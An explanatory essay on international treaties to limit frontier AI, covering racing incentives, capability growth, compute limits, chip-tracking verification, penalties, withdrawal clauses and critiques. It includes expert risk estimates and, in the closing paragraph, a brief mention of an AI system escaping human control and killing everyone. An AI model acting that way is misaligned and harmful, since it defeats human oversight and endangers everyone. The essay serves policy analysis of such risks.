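| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | −70 |
| 10% | Build | −30 | −50 |
| 1% | Hold back | 0 | −25 |
| 1% | Build | 15 | −5 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does too. If the rival builds, the country faces that risk anyway, so it does better to build than to fall behind. Much like the students who knew the threshold for catastrophe, both governments have good reason to keep a promise not to build, as long as each trusts the other to keep it. Inspections that show the rival is holding back might be enough to sustain the agreement without any penalty.

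If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so the two are back in the prisoners' dilemma. This holds until the risk reaches 4 per cent, where the average loss from a catastrophe equals the value of the lead. If the lead were worth 100 instead of 20, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

Experts disagree about which of these situations is closer to reality. In the estimates Grey and Segerie collected, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, put it below 0.01 per cent. AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction within a century at 14.4 per cent on average. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because people define the catastrophe differently and often give no date. But a government that believed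 Bengio would have much more reason to hold back than one that believed LeCun.

Some sceptics doubt that such percentages mean much. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have long criticised predictions of environmental catastrophe. They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, but see little evidence that AI systems act on motives of their own. They acknowledge that they have no special expertise in AI.

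Nearly every government accepts that warming is dangerous, yet countries still free ride on others' emissions cuts. Agreement on the danger would do more to make countries comply with an AI treaty, because a country that built a dangerous AI system could greatly increase the risk to itself.

### A five-year cycle and a 3.6-month doubling

Parties to the Paris Agreement file new plans every five years, but the length of task that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and report the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

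At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year and about 100,000-fold in five years. The trend may well not last that long, but even if each doubling took a year, the length would still grow 32-fold in the five years between rounds of Paris plans. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models equals nearly two doublings at the present rate.

International agreements are usually slow to take effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention still wasn't in force in March 2026, 18 months after it opened for signature. An AI agreement would need a body that could change the agreement's limits within weeks, without sending each change to national parliaments. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on the chemicals it covers without ratifying a new amendment, but they had years to see the results of each step. Governments may be reluctant to give an international body power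 to act so quickly on something they consider vital to their security.

### How low should the limit be?

Most draft agreements on frontier AI would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which state a number of arithmetic operations that no training run may exceed:

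| Proposal | Maximum operations in one training run |
| --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ |

OpenAI probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The lowest proposed limit would stop companies from training another model on that scale, while the highest would allow training runs about 50 times as large. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand largely because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. The students who didn't know where catastrophe began mostly failed to avoid it, and negotiators would face the same uncertainty.

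A limit on compute also wouldn't stop progress. Finke points out that developers would keep improving their models with better data and algorithms. The draft by Aaron Scher and his colleagues therefore restricts research too, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Companies could keep running existing models but would have to stop research aimed at more capable ones.

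AI research is harder to inspect than a data centre, since a good idea may fit on one page. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and at present few people have the skill to improve on the most advanced AI systems, so inspectors would know whom to interview. If AI systems take over much of the research, fewer people will be able to report a breach, though the work may leave more traces on monitored chips.

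### Checking what the chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because so few companies control key steps in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A register could record the movement of every new chip from the factory to a data centre. It would show where each chip should be, but not how it was being used, and it would omit chips sold before the records began.

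Inspectors could start almost immediately with low-tech methods. They would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. But the owner might have other chips at undeclared sites, and a camera can't show what a chip is calculating.

A chip could also report its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. A government may prefer this to admitting inspectors, because it would reveal only the chip's general location. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another device to reply in its place.

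Inspectors could check whether a data centre had broken a training limit by accounting for its computing time. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun some of them on computers that both sides trusted. They would then calculate whether the time left over was enough to hide a forbidden run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million. Inspectors could rule out such a run only by accounting for more than 92 per cent of the year's work. They would need to account for even more if there were several data centres, because an operator can split one run among them. Both sides would also have to trust the computers used for the reruns not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart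 describe as a tall order.

Special hardware might reduce the need to inspect every computing job. Engineers could attach a secure processor to each chip to take snapshots of its memory and check them against the declared work. Both would sit inside a case that destroyed the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for testing within two years and fitted to existing chips. A simpler method is to put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers to its users, but not the large amount of data the groups would have to exchange to train a large model together.

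Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal breaches that no monitoring device would catch, including secret sites and forbidden research. Many existing arrangements rely on them, but they work only if someone knows about the breach and is willing to risk disclosing it. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than a decade before Pasechnik exposed it.

Governments might also want to test one another's models directly. Secure hardware could let them run an agreed test without seeing the model's weights. The hardware could help confirm that the operator had supplied the right model, but not that the test would detect every dangerous ability.

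Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify compliance with an AI agreement even if they needed to very soon, although most of the technical methods would take years to develop. Until then, inspectors could compensate for much of the missing technology with more physical access. That assumes strong political will, and the United States and the Soviet Union took decades to accept inspections of their own nuclear sites.

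### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how far the compute needed for a dangerous model can fall before each of three methods stops working: controlling monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips fails first, while monitored and new chips remain manageable even under a low compute limit. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

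The table combines their findings on satellite images with a rough calculation of how quickly each size of site could exceed the proposed limits, again assuming each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | What a satellite would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |
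| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | A very large site that is difficult to hide |

A stricter limit on the computation used to train an AI model might prevent a larger number of dangerous models, but it would be much harder to enforce. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations would require a site that satellites could probably find. A site with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month, and inspectors would have trouble telling it from an ordinary commercial building.

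The boundary at around 10,000 chips rests on one analysis of satellite images, which found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could disguise its cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Several small sites could also work together on one run.

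Many chips are available for a secret project. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, but roughly a million would still be left. If governments reliably tracked every new chip, nobody could add to this untraced stock, and it would gradually wear out.

Better algorithms would make the existing hidden chips more useful in the meantime. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in just over two years. The limit could therefore gradually stop preventing the models it was meant to prevent, even if inspectors did everything correctly. Governments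 would have to keep lowering it until they could no longer find the sites that broke it. This is the main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

### Ways to punish a cheat

Once inspectors find a breach, other countries still have to impose penalties that outweigh what the violator gains from it. Draft agreements modeled on earlier treaties rely on sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. Other countries could impose sanctions on either country without the Council, but they would have to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

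Withholding chips would be more closely connected to the offence. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe in which member countries would regulate their own frontier AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny essential supplies to countries that stayed out. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's combination of trade limits and aid. Withholding chips could work well against a country that imports all its advanced chips, but any country could keep using the chips it already had.

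The threat is weaker against China, which makes its own, less advanced chips and has faced American export controls since 2022. China would have a reason to comply only if doing so ended those controls, just as Iran had less reason to respect its nuclear limits once American sanctions had returned anyway. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, argues that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and make cooperation harder. The threat would work against the United States only if Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to stop supplying an ally that helps protect them.

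Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify whether each country enforces agreed standards on its own AI developers. Members would then ban imports of goods whose production involved AI developed in uncertified countries. As in Nordhaus's climate club, exporters would press their governments to join. But it would be much harder to prove that a carmaker had used a model from an uncertified country to help design a car than to calculate the carbon emitted in making a tonne of steel, which an inspector can do from the fuel and electricity used.

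Governments could also build enforcement into AI chips. A chip might need a licence that expired every few weeks, which an international body could refuse to renew. Finke describes a stronger version in which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A country that broke the agreement would lose its computing power at once, without a vote or a trade war.

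Governments might refuse an agreement that lets a rival shut down their AI chips so quickly. The rival could use its key during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, and by then hospitals and banks might depend on the same chips. Governments might be more willing to accept the threat if it applied only to chips reserved for training, but engineers would first have to find a reliable way to separate training from everyday use.

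If no agreed penalty works, countries might resort to sabotage. Hatz discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power limits its AI development because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. This arrangement requires no treaty or court. But a government could misjudge how close a rival was to a breakthrough, and an attack on a data centre might start a war.

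### Leaving at four months' notice

Finke assumes that chips with shared keys won't be available, and that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to limit training compute. He expects the great powers to lose little materially by breaking it, so their main reason to comply would be their reputation. He adds that reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. The Paris Agreement is a discouraging precedent, since the United States left it twice despite the risk to its reputation.

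A new government can also abandon its predecessor's promises. Grey and Segerie give the example of President Trump cancelling President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the US government. Other countries would have reason to question how long an American promise on AI would last.

Finke's agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This would give governments time to work out what counts as safe. But because the end date would be known, developers who expected the limit to disappear could prepare for much larger training runs and start them the day after it ended.

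A member could also leave early because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and has begun building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the site was ready. The Paris Agreement requires longer notice, as do about 70 per cent of the agreements in a sample of 86.

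In four months, the task length that METR measures would double slightly more than once. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more time to persuade the country to stay, but would keep all of them bound while an outsider caught up. The calculation also assumes that members can't see an outsider's chips arriving. If they tracked chips well, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period.

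A government could abuse the same clause by calling a rival's ordinary progress an extraordinary event, and nobody could force it to stay. Finke would leave the clause out if every country capable of frontier development had joined. He cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty, which members could not leave for about 14 years. But Downs and his colleagues found that members broke it repeatedly. A government that can't leave legally may cheat in secret instead, which is worse for the others because they won't know to respond.

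### The case against a treaty

Critics of AI safety agreements often start by arguing that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hatz lists the main differences they raise: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies do much of the work, software is hard to detect, development is fast and unpredictable, and experts disagree about the danger. Millions of ordinary businesses that have no use for weapons-grade uranium can use AI chips. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This makes nuclear agreements worth studying even if they shouldn't be copied.

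A small group of leading countries might also use a treaty to protect its position. A treaty that let companies keep selling their existing models but stopped anyone from training better ones would shield today's leaders from new competitors. The World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the UN, in which all countries are represented and have equal chances to develop AI. This would be fairer, but it would require the same negotiations among nearly 200 governments that have made climate agreements so difficult.

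Whoever ran the system would have considerable power. An international body might decide which training runs could go ahead, keep a list of every advanced chip and be able to switch some of them off. Scher and his colleagues also propose an internationally monitored AI project as one condition for ending their agreement. Finke concedes that such a project could become powerful compared with any one of its members. A government that gained control of the project or the inspectors could use them against its rivals.

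Slower AI development could also mean less economic growth and longer waits for new medical treatments. For example, if unrestricted AI would have raised growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year, a limit that prevented this for five years would leave the economy about 9 per cent smaller than it could have been. These losses are uncertain, and people could still find better uses for existing models, but supporters of a limit have to show that it would reduce the danger enough to justify them.

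Others doubt that AI will change society as quickly as its abilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI could transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, governments have more time to respond than METR's figures suggest.

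They favour many kinds of defence against AI risks and consider societal resilience the most neglected. This could mean securing hospital computers against attack, preparing for pandemics or helping people who lose their jobs. Resilience is easier to achieve without a treaty because, as with vaccination, the country that pays for it gets most of the benefit. It would help against many kinds of misuse whether or not an agreement held. It offers much less protection against an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone because, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from that mistake.
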